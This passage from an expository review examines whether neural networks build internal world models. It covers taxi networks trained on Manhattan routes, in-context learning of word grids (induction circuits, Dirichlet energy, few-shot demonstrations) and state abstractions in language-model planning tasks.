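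They then "teleported" the taxi to test whether the network uses these directions. Suppose the taxi is one move south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the direction for its true position and add the one for an intersection just west of the destination. If the network relies on the encoded position, it should now choose east. Across 200 such scenes, it chose the move that fitted the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the directions for random intersections. In a larger set of scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

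A map shows where each street leads as well as which intersections exist, so Beckmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the network represents the streets. First, they fitted linear probes to read from the activations which intersection each possible move would lead to, including moves the taxi didn't take. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of the fitting. Second, they inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise averaged-out prompt, fed the network a move, and looked for the intersection whose signal grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%.

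The evidence for streets is therefore weaker than the evidence for intersections. Some of the gap may come from the steering test. While a smaller network was training, its steering score fell by almost half even as the probe's score kept rising. So Beckmann and colleagues count success in steering as evidence for a street but don't count failure as evidence against one.

The network mostly carries a running estimate of its position forward, much as a recurrent network would, rather than recomputing it from the whole list of turns at every step. When the team erased position information from the activations stored at earlier steps, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they instead subtracted the average signal of each earlier turn, accuracy stayed at 99.0%.

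The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in its activations where the angle gives the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but arrivals fell from 94% to 23% on rides that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi head roughly that way.

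### Why a good map can still produce illegal turns

The network stores its intersections in superposition. It has 4,516 intersection directions, but 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. On average, a direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, a cosine similarity of about 0.67. When the network signals the taxi's position with strength s, the nearest wrong intersection therefore also gets a signal of about 0.67s, and noise can make the two signals equal by closing a gap of only about 0.33s.

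On typical compression-test routes, Beckmann and colleagues measured signals of around 450 and noise of around 50. The gap between the correct intersection and the wrong ones was about 150, or three times the noise. In one common kind of failure, the signal dropped to 244, leaving a gap of only 80. A wrong intersection can then have the strongest signal, and the network favours the turns that are legal there.

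The signal gets especially weak when the taxi has already made many moves and still has many left. The routes used for Vafa and colleagues' map covered a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. States with at least 60 moves made and 20 remaining were 0.1% of ordinary states and 5.4% of states in this test, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the strongest intersection in the position code was a wrong one whose direction overlapped with the true one's. In another quarter, the true intersection was still the strongest, but weaker signals from wrong ones had promoted the illegal turn. In 29%, the code was so corrupted that the strongest intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. In most of the rest, the network had begun to signal that it should stop while still far from its destination. Clearing the noise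 from the position code just before the illegal turn removed 63% to 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of failure.

Most confusions do no immediate harm because of how the network arranges its directions. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves, and 91% of intersections lie closer to the average direction of their own set than to that of any other. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. If the taxi is at a corner with exits north and east, the intersection the network is most likely to confuse it with tends to have the same exits, so the next turn is usually legal either way. The network can then correct its running estimate from earlier positions. In the large random-walk network, about two in three slips ended within five moves. But this arrangement helps only with legality, so a taxi in the wrong place can still make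 a legal turn in the wrong direction.

This grouping by legal moves resembles the next-token partition that the later fine-tuning experiments found on the line and in Othello, where it suggested that the networks had merged states. In the taxi network, the representations of these intersections are close together but still distinct, so a tendency to treat the intersections alike doesn't show that the network has lost the information that distinguishes them.

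Early in training, however, the network may merge different intersections. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through 300,000 training steps. After 1,500 steps, its average activations gave the complete set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but a new visit could be reliably identified for only 9% of them. This coarse state made the network navigate badly, and only 3% of rides in the map test stayed on real streets. By the end of training, 99.6% of intersections were reliably identifiable and 95% of rides stayed on real streets.

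### What a stronger position signal repairs

If the model's internal map is good but its signal for the current intersection is weak, strengthening that signal should help. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection to the model's activations after every move and repeated all three behavioural tests.

| Test of the random-walk network | Unedited | With a stronger signal | Share of failures removed |
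|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite 75% detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

(The unedited detour score is higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues found, which came from a smaller sample.)

The first result is good evidence for the explanation. The other two are weaker evidence, since three-quarters of the detour failures remain. Some of these have little to do with illegal turns, because the network also stopped in the wrong place on about 11% of detour rides. The edit also supplies the correct position from outside at every step, so it shows only that the rest of the network can use a clear position. Finding that position is part of driving, and the network doesn't do it reliably.

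The case against the compression test is stronger. The test is meant to detect when a network fails to recognise that two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair they could read the same correct intersection from the activations after both routes. They then kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. The test therefore mostly detects errors made later, during long continuations. A bad network can also score too high, because it may produce the same wrong continuations after both routes. After 200 training steps, the small network scored 0.40, although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the streets.

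Vafa and colleagues could reply that a state, in the Myhill–Nerode sense, is a set of continuations, so a network that continues differently after equivalent routes is not treating them as the same state. That fairly describes the network's behaviour, which their paper set out to measure, but it doesn't support the further claim, in MIT's version, that the network had no accurate map inside.

Longer training also reduces the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They report that ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65 and 85% success with 75% detours. Beckmann and colleagues got 0.52 and 78% when they ran the tests on the same network, so the scores depend on the details of the evaluation. A version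 that also learned to predict its own next internal state did somewhat better. In the map test, the small next-token network lost its position about a third as often as the large one, although their maps were about equally good.

### The shortest-path networks

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, and for these the defence fails.

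| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting works more than half the time | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the full set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the goal compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

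Always guessing the most common set of legal moves would score 9.6% on the fourth row, so these two networks do only a little better than that. They do keep track of compass direction. Vafa and colleagues' criticism that the map is incoherent therefore holds for these networks, which are also the ones a user would have been most likely to trust. The shortest-path network found the best route 97% of the time even though most of its map was missing or unusable.

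"Missing" may be too strong a word for some of the map. The original linear probe identified the current intersection from the shortest-path network 91% of the time. In a separate comparison, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe identified the intersection in 92% of cases, against 54% for their averaged directions. But when they used the probe's directions to teleport the taxi, it worked only 20.5% of the time, against 35.5% for the averaged ones. So the position can often be read from the network, though perhaps not in the form the network uses. Their methods also look for a single direction per intersection, so a network that stored its position in a more complicated way would score badly even if it used that information well. These two networks are unlikely to have such a map, because a usable map in any form should have helped them recover from one wrong turn.

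### What the routes teach

The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of data. The noisy shortest-path network's map was far worse than the random-walk network's, although both networks had the same architecture. The shortest-path network also processed more tokens in training, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, but with more repetition.

Shortest paths leave out much of the map. At any corner on the way to a given destination, usually only one turn is right. Legal turns in the wrong direction and turns into buildings are both missing from the data, so the network has no basis for telling them apart. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where a network that learns from good games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A random walk, by contrast, eventually takes every exit from each intersection, arriving from every direction and heading to all sorts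 of destinations.

This also makes the behavioural tests somewhat unfair to the shortest-path networks, because the tests count every legal turn as one the network should accept. A network that predicts shortest paths perfectly should give a pointless turn a probability near zero. That could lower its scores on compression and distinction, but it doesn't explain the failures after a detour, when the network only has to find a route from its current position.

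Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on 4×4 grids whose intersections had new names in every example, so that no network could memorise a map. A network trained on random walks formed an internal grid of coordinates by its middle layers. From layer 8 onwards, it could complete loops even after the researchers erased its record of earlier directions. Another network was trained to produce shortest paths after seeing a route that visited every intersection once. It was perfect on that task but completed only 3.6% of straight crossings of a 5×5 grid. It clearly merged states, giving nearly identical representations to places that mirrored each other across the grid's middle line. Further training with random walks as context improved its results, but it still depended on the record of directions at every layer. The comparison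 is imperfect because the two kinds of network also had different tasks. The last layers of the random-walk network also grouped places by their available moves, as in the taxi network.

Training on random data does not guarantee legal outputs, however, because targeted attacks still made the chess network trained on random games play illegal moves. Ninety million walks can cover Manhattan's 4,580 intersections thoroughly, but no dataset comes close to covering chess. The chess experiments also suggest that detours are a fairly easy test. Always playing the legal move to which the chess network gave the lowest probability caused an illegal reply in 52% of games, fewer than random moves did and far fewer than the targeted attack. A search for the taxi network's weak spots might find failures despite its perfect score with 10% detours.

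### From behaviour to what is inside

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how well that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and warns that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, and failing one does not rule it out. The taxi networks illustrate both points. All three passed the next-token test, though two had poor maps, and the one with a good map failed half of the compression test.

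*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing competence, when another factor may have caused it. In the random-walk network, that factor would be the weak position signal. Such a defence can excuse any failure, but it is convincing here because teleportation gave Beckmann and colleagues independent evidence of the map, and a specific repair reduced the failures. The same methods gave no such grounds for excusing the failures of the shortest-path networks.

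Two behavioural measures, the distinction and detour tests, put the random-walk network far ahead of the other two networks, as the internal measurements later did. But the behavioural evidence was misleading about how good that network was in absolute terms. That judgment came mainly from the compression score and the reconstructed map, the two measures that a few bad routes could spoil.

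## Graphs learned from a prompt: representations that are present but not always used

The networks in the Othello, orbit and taxi experiments learned their domains from millions of training examples, but a language model in few-shot use has to learn a new situation from the prompt alone. Several recent experiments use a made-up grid of words to test whether a pretrained model works out the layout and whether it can then use it.

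### A grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (the letters stand for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 everyday words at random on a 4×4 grid, so that a word's neighbours had nothing to do with its meaning. For example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | milk | sand |
| Row 2 | sun | plane | opera | car |
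| Row 3 | egg | house | box | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

They then took a random walk over the grid, moving one square at a time, and gave the list of visited words to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On this grid, a walk could begin "apple, bird, plane, sun, egg". The prompt does not mention a grid. The model predicts the next word, and its score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

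To see what the model represents, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the recent part of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they vary most. After a long enough walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable, slightly bent grid. When the graph was a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the prompt had put them.

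The words' old meanings sometimes persist. When the words were the days of the week arranged in a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle still appeared in the first two directions, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the next two. Even so, with enough context, the model predicted according to the scrambled ring.

### Dirichlet energy

Plots like these are easy to over-read, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the activations match the graph. If h_i is the average activation for word i, the Dirichlet energy is

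E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours i and j

The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs, neighbours or not, makes different models easier to compare.

Among the four words in the top left corner of the grid, the neighbouring pairs are apple–bird, apple–sun, bird–plane and sun–plane, and the other two pairs are diagonal.

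| Activations of the four words | Energy | Sum over all six pairs | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four perpendicular directions of length 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Corners of a unit square, arranged as on the grid | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The same corners with "bird" and "plane" swapped | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| All four identical | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The last row shows a weakness of the raw measure, which is lowest when the model cannot tell the words apart at all. Park and colleagues rule out that case in their experiments because the plotted words stay distinct.

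In their runs, the energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They also considered the simpler possibility that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. On a ring of 50 words, a perfect copier that needs to see a word only once would score about 87% after 100 words (1 − 0.98^100). Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve, or the one for a copier that needs two sightings. But the model could still be copying less efficiently, needing more repetitions before it predicts with confidence.

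### How much copying explains

Arditi (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama copies in this way. An induction circuit is a well-known transformer mechanism built from two kinds of attention head (the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones). Previous-token heads record at each word which word came before it. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and make whatever followed them a more likely prediction. In a random walk, whatever followed a word before is one of its neighbours, so copying it always gives a legal answer.

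Arditi switched off heads in the same model to test this. Accuracy was about 0.90 with every head working. It fell to about 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85.

The same circuit could also produce the grid in the plots. A previous-token head mixes some of the last word's activation into the current one, and the last word is always a neighbour. Averaged over a long walk, each word's activation becomes its own plus a blend of its neighbours'. The four-word example shows how far this goes. Start with the perpendicular directions a, b, s and p for "apple", "bird", "sun" and "plane", and add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

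- apple becomes a + ½b + ½s
- bird becomes b + ½a + ½p
- plane becomes p + ½b + ½s

Apple minus bird is ½a − ½b + ½s − ½p, which has squared length 1. Apple minus plane is a − p, which has squared length 2. The other sides and diagonals match by symmetry, so the four words sit on the corners of a unit square. The normalised energy has dropped from 0.67 to 0.50, though no step computes a layout. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, and a plot of the result showed a clear 4×4 grid.

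Switching off the induction heads made accuracy collapse but left the grid in the model's activations intact. Switching off the previous-token heads destroyed both the grid and the accuracy. These results fit the view that the geometry is a by-product of copying.

Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads work from the first word onwards. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory, in which one process acts as the context grows and another acts from layer to layer. Together they favour "low-frequency" representations, which vary little between neighbours and so have low energy.

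### Evidence for more than copying

Park and colleagues had run their own small causal test, in which they changed the last word's activation along the two plotted directions to match another word's and checked whether the model then predicted a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, it did so 57% of the time when they changed two directions and 68% when they changed three, compared with 17% with no edit. So these directions affect the prediction. But they also help identify the word, and an induction circuit uses the word's identity for its lookup, so the result is compatible with copying.

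In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring made of the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal shares of each, both layouts appeared in the activations at once, in perpendicular directions. The team argues that a copying circuit would have produced a single blend. They also took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and pasted it into a ring prompt that ended on the same word. Activations from the late layers shifted the predictions towards that word's neighbours on the grid, including words that had never appeared next to it in the ring prompt.

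The pasting result is weaker than it looks, because those links could have occurred in the grid prompt that supplied the activation. The model may have copied them there, and the paste may have carried the answer across. A second intervention, which partly avoids this problem, added one general "grid minus ring" direction. It recovered about 45% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt but had much less effect on the unseen links. The team's energy measure also rose slightly for the ring when it should have fallen, from 0.785 with a short walk to 0.828 with a long one. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and structure inference operate in parallel.

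*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a better-designed test. Each place on a hidden 4×4 grid has four words, and every visit produces one of them at random. The researchers withheld some pairs of words from the prompt even though their places were neighbours. The model still scored these pairs above pairs from non-neighbouring places. It could not have done this by recalling the pairs, since they never occurred in the prompt. It must have treated the words for each place as partly interchangeable, which is a step towards representing the place itself.

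### A delay of a few tokens

Whatever produces the grid, it might be useful for something other than predicting the next step of the walk. Lepori, Linzen, Yuan and Filippova tested whether models can use the grid in other contexts or whether it is inert, meaning present but unused. They first confirmed that the activations come to mirror the grid in four open models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2).

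Their simplest experiment changes only where the walk appears in the conversation. In one condition, the walk begins the model's own reply, and the model continues it. In the other, the user gives the walk and asks for the next word, so a few formatting tokens come between the last word and the answer. Over 1,000 assignments of words to places, the models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second.

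The activations matched the grid about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better in the one where the models failed. Longer walks did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert.

Arditi's mechanism would explain the pattern. An induction circuit copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. When the walk is the start of the reply, the current token is the last word visited, so the circuit has a useful continuation to copy. When formatting tokens follow the walk, the current token is one of those instead, and the circuit has nothing useful to copy. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, success in the easy condition is no more informative about the grid than failure in the hard one.

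### Two steps down

In the second task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the model must apply a rule to the grid. The prompt gives the walk and then pairs of words related by the rule, for example "two steps down". On the grid above, this rule pairs "apple" with "egg" and "sun" with "rock". Given a new word such as "opera", the model should answer "code". Recalling neighbours isn't enough, because "code" never comes directly after "opera" in a walk.

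The open models did poorly on every combination of graph and rule. Their best grid results, about 40%, were on the 4×4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules.

For one-step rules a model could ignore the examples and name any neighbour it had seen. This strategy would score:

| Graph | Accuracy from naming a random neighbour |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
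| 4×4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5×5 grid | 31.2% |

The two-step rule on the 4×4 grid has a different shortcut. Only eight pairs of words are two steps apart vertically, with no word in more than one pair, and the prompt shows six of them. If the question word is "opera" and the other pair not shown is "car" and "phone", the six pairs and "opera" use up 13 of the 16 words. That leaves "code", "car" and "phone", so a model that only avoids words already used will be right one time in three. Since 40% is not far above that, it is little evidence that the models used the grid at all.

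To test whether the models had been unable to work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of every word's coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models got above 75% on the 4×4 grid. So the examples were enough to convey the rule once the layout was in plain text. The comparison is imperfect, because written coordinates also let a model do the task by simple arithmetic.

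The activations suggest that the model went wrong by not fully carrying the grid layout from the walk to the example pairs, where it had to learn the rule from that layout. Words in the example pairs had higher Dirichlet energy than the same words in the walk, which means their activations reflected the grid less clearly.

Models that reason in writing before they answer could get around this by writing out the grid. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on walks of 1,500 words. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The walks contained enough information, since a 4×4 grid allows 48 different moves and a walk of that length makes each one about 31 times on average. The Gemini models scored near 100% when given the coordinates. They could often describe the hidden structure as a 4×4 or 5×5 grid when asked, though the grading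 was lenient and did not check where they placed the words. Telling the models the grid's size helped but did not make them perfect.

Restricting written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy but sometimes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's, in many cases by a lot. All four models are now several generations old.

### Solved problems from other grids

A model might also fail because it doesn't relate the walk to the word pairs. Lepori and colleagues tried to rule this out by putting three worked problems in one prompt, all with the same words in the same places, and saw no real improvement. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, word pairs and correct answer. They assigned the words to places afresh each time, so copying an answer from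 an earlier grid doesn't help, but the same method still solves the problem.

The team tested nine models on five kinds of graph, including grids of different sizes and one whose edges wrap around. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and then levelled off. It rose even when the demonstrations used different kinds of graph from the question. Demonstrations that lacked the walk or the word pairs, or that paired words at random, helped much less.

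To test how much of the gain comes from using the grid, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which keeps its words but scrambles the links between them. The three Qwen3 models (with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) did almost as well as before. They had evidently learned from the demonstrations to rule out words already used, and the researchers accept that this elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement.

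This does not account for all of the improvement from demonstrations. Among answers on the 4×4 grid that were one of the three remaining words, accuracy was higher with demonstrations than without, and above the one in three expected from guessing. The difference was modest for Llama-3.2-3B and considerable for larger models.

The clearest gains came from three closed models: Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra. The researchers told them to answer with a single word and turned off their written reasoning, except for Gemini's, which they set to low. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, far more than elimination could give on a 4×4 grid. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered these models' accuracy, so they must have used the links in it. The earlier failures therefore do not reflect a fixed limit of language models, or even a need for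 written reasoning.

### The same grid in a different place

Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether demonstrations improve the open models' internal representation of the grid. They trained a probe to project each word's activation onto a plane (or into four dimensions for the grid that wraps around) so that neighbours lie close together. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random pair of neighbours is closer together than a random pair of non-neighbours. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1.

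In the middle layers of the smallest Qwen3 model on the 4×4 grid, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The Dirichlet energy hardly changed either. So the model encoded the grid about equally well with and without demonstrations, but not very well in either case, perhaps partly because the walks were only 48 to 80 words long.

The grid's location in the activations changed. All the words in the walk shifted together by roughly the same amount, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the plane of the grid. The angle means little by itself, since the activations have 2,560 dimensions and a random direction would be about 88 degrees from any given plane. The researchers note that their interpretation does not rest on the angle alone.

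The plane also turns. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the last-layer planes with no demonstrations and with 16 overlapped by only 0.19, an angle of about 64 degrees. Between 16 and 32 demonstrations the overlap was 0.88, so most of the turn happens within the first 16. A probe trained without demonstrations scored only 0.66 on activations from prompts with 16, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on those prompts. The relative positions of the words stayed much the same. The model seems to keep its map but store it in a different format, perhaps one that later layers can use more easily.

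### Does the model use the grid more?

To find out, the researchers erased the grid from the model's activations. At every layer, they took the activation of each word in the walk, subtracted the part that lay in the probe's plane, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed an equally large part in random directions. They measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell.

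If demonstrations make a model rely more on the grid, erasing the grid should do more damage relative to the control. In all 15 combinations of the three Qwen3 models and five graphs it did, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. The averages over the 15 are less impressive:

| Fall in log probability of the correct answer | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
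| Grid directions erased | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random directions erased | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Erasing the grid lowered the correct answer's probability by about 8% both with and without demonstrations. The average difference comes entirely from the control, erasing random directions, which hurt less once there were demonstrations. One defense of the comparison is that demonstrations make the model generally more robust, so damage that stays constant while other damage shrinks has become relatively more important. Using relative drops in probability, the researchers also report that erasing the grid tends to hurt more with demonstrations. But without demonstrations, the control did more harm than erasing the grid in 14 of the 15 cases, so it is affecting something the model needs, and it is not clear what.

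The erasure was also incomplete. With 16 demonstrations, a new probe on the same model's middle layers still scored about 0.68 after it, well above chance, so the small effect may understate how much the model uses the grid. On balance, the interventions are modest evidence for greater use. They were also done on the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy barely depended on the order of the walk. GPT-6.1-Terra's behaviour is much better evidence that a model uses the links, but outside researchers cannot probe or edit that model's activations.

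Two other observations from the open models are easier to interpret. With demonstrations, the representations of the words in the example pairs matched the grid better. Lepori and colleagues had found the grid only faintly represented in those words. The middle and later layers also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the example pairs when producing the answer.

### Puzzles, websites and Othello

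Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations on three less artificial kinds of task, with Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. In Mind2Web, the model has to give the next action on a website, and the test covered 1,373 steps in 177 tasks. For Othello, the model saw a list of 8 to 52 moves and had to add a legal one, but the prompt didn't mention the game. The demonstrations came from other puzzles, websites and games. Performance on all three kinds of task improved with more demonstrations.

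These gains are harder to attribute to better use of a world model, because simple strategies can score well on some of the measures. Exact solutions to the ARC puzzles were rare, so the researchers counted correctly coloured cells. Copying the input grid unchanged gets 51.4% of cells right on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57.2% on the second. In Othello, a square picked at random from all 64 is a legal move 15.9% of the time, and a random empty square is legal 41.4% of the time. A model that learned from the demonstrations only that squares never repeat could therefore more than double its score without tracking any disc's colour. The researchers did not repeat the probing and erasure on these tasks.

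### What accuracy and encoding say about each other

Few-shot accuracy and the quality of the encoded state can change independently. A few formatting tokens lowered accuracy without degrading the model's encoding of the grid in the walk, and demonstrations raised accuracy while leaving that encoding about the same. For the Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed nearly level even when shuffling removed most of the structure to encode. A model with a poor few-shot score may therefore still represent the state, and a good probe score does not predict that a model will succeed.

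A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the model has begun to use its representation of the graph, unless the experiment rules out shortcuts such as elimination. Shuffling the walk is an easy way to check, and it works on closed models too. It showed a sharper difference between GPT-6.1-Terra and the Qwen3 models than the erasure experiments showed between prompts with and without demonstrations.

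But the separation between encoding and accuracy depends on which tokens are probed. Probe scores stayed flat at the words of the walk, while at the words of the example pairs, where the model has to apply the rule, the encoding improved as accuracy rose. Accuracy may depend on having the state represented at the right tokens, and probing the walk may measure only how much information about the state is available to draw on. Editing the activations to restore the grid at the example pairs, with no demonstrations in the prompt, would test this directly.

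## Objects, programs and places in text: how much state language models keep

The researchers defined the state in the word-grid experiments, but ordinary text comes with no such definition. A story about a key in a drawer may also mention the drawer's colour, the day of the week and who is in the room. Which of these facts belong to the state depends on what can happen next.

Early attempts to find such states gave conflicting results. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained small classifiers on language models' activations and could read off the condition of objects in a text and the relations between them. In 2023, Kim and Schuster had little success with a similar but harder task. Models do seem to encode real places. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark in which Llama 2 represented geographic space and calendar time linearly. But a model can store a city's location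 during training because it is fixed, while a key's location in a text can change with every sentence.

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) explains the conflict by pointing out that researchers had looked for the complete state, although many tasks need only part of it.

### Three levels of detail

To say which part, they use a theory from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. A small example shows how it works. A robot stands at one of three boxes in a row. A key and a coin are each in a box or in the robot's hands. The robot can move one box left or right, pick up an object from the box it is at, or put one down there. The task ends when the key is in box 3, wherever the coin is. The robot loses one point for every action, and an illegal action loses it an extra point and changes nothing.

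| Situation | Robot | Key | Coin | Best action | Fewest actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | box 1 | held | box 2 | right | 3 |
| B | box 1 | held | box 3 | right | 3 |
| C | box 2 | held | box 3 | right | 2 |

A state abstraction φ puts states into groups, and the theory ranks abstractions by what they preserve:

- **All dynamics.** If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), every action earns the same reward in both states and leads to each group with the same probability. This keeps A, B and C apart. For example, the robot can go right and pick up the coin from A but not from B.
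- **Action values.** If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q* is the total reward for taking that action and acting perfectly afterwards. A and B can now share a group, because the coin is out of reach in both and the best plan never involves it. C stays separate because the robot is closer to finishing.
- **The best action.** If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the same action is best in both. All three situations can share a group.

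Before the key reaches box 3, there are 36 possible situations (three places for the robot, three for the key and four for the coin). A representation must distinguish all 36 to preserve the dynamics, but it needs 27 groups to preserve action values and four to preserve the best action: left, right, pick up the key and put down the key. These four groups are the equivalent of the next-token partition for a model trained to output perfect solutions.

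### What a model keeps while it plans

Li, Cao and Cheung built a larger version of this task. The prompt describes which of several containers each object is in, where the objects should end up and, in some versions, the actions taken so far. The model has to write the remaining actions. The researchers trained probes with one hidden layer on the activations at the latest token, which the model uses to choose what to write next.

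Mistral-7B solved 2% of the problems with two worked examples in the prompt, and 92% after fine-tuning. The table shows how well the probes did before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The middle column gives the coarsest abstraction that needs each fact.

| Fact | Needed for | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the next object to handle is (left, right, here or in hand) | Best action | 46 | 92 |
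| Which object to handle next | Best action | 32 | 83 |
| What is in the agent's own container | Action values | 54 | 95 |
| Where the agent is | Action values | 59 | 99 |
| Which containers to visit, in order | Action values | 10 | 59 |
| What the agent is holding | Action values | 31 | 30 |
| What is in every container | All dynamics | 8 | 9 |
| The containers' names | None of the three | 18 | 18 |

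Fine-tuning therefore mostly strengthened representations of facts that bear on the goal. Strict scoring doesn't explain the low score in the "every container" row. The probe had to list a container's contents exactly, but the same standard applied to the agent's own container. The score for what the agent is holding doesn't fit the pattern, because it did not improve even though identifying the legal actions requires this information.

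A change to the task supports this interpretation. When the researchers added painting to the agent's actions and colours to the goal, a probe on a fine-tuned Llama 2 could partly detect whether a nearby object lacked a given colour, with its score rising from 0 to 38. The objects' actual colours remained almost undetectable, with a score of 2.

Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models mostly discard the information needed to predict how the world changes, but their data suggest a weaker conclusion. In the fine-tuned Llama 2, a probe on the activations at the words for the objects recovered their locations with a score of 96. The information was therefore in the network, though not at the token where the model was choosing its next action, and the model could still retrieve it from there when needed. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) builds this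 distinction into its design by distinguishing between what a decoder can read from a single hidden state and what it has to gather across several sentences.

This may also explain why random data didn't help here as it did with the taxi networks, which learned a much better map from random walks than from shortest paths. When Li, Cao and Cheung added random legal moves to the fine-tuning data, the average score for the facts that determine the dynamics fell slightly, from 31 to 27. The taxi networks had to store the map of Manhattan in their weights, but here the prompt describes the whole situation, so a model has less need to copy it into the latest token.

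The researchers also suggest that Othello networks may represent the board only because the legal moves nearly determine it. This overstates the connection, since many discs can change colour without affecting which moves are legal. But they are right that a task can show which abstraction a model uses only if the abstractions differ on that task. The study also didn't edit activations, so the facts that can be read from them might have no effect on the models' output, and the models it tested (Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia) are all old now.

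### Two ways to follow a series of swaps

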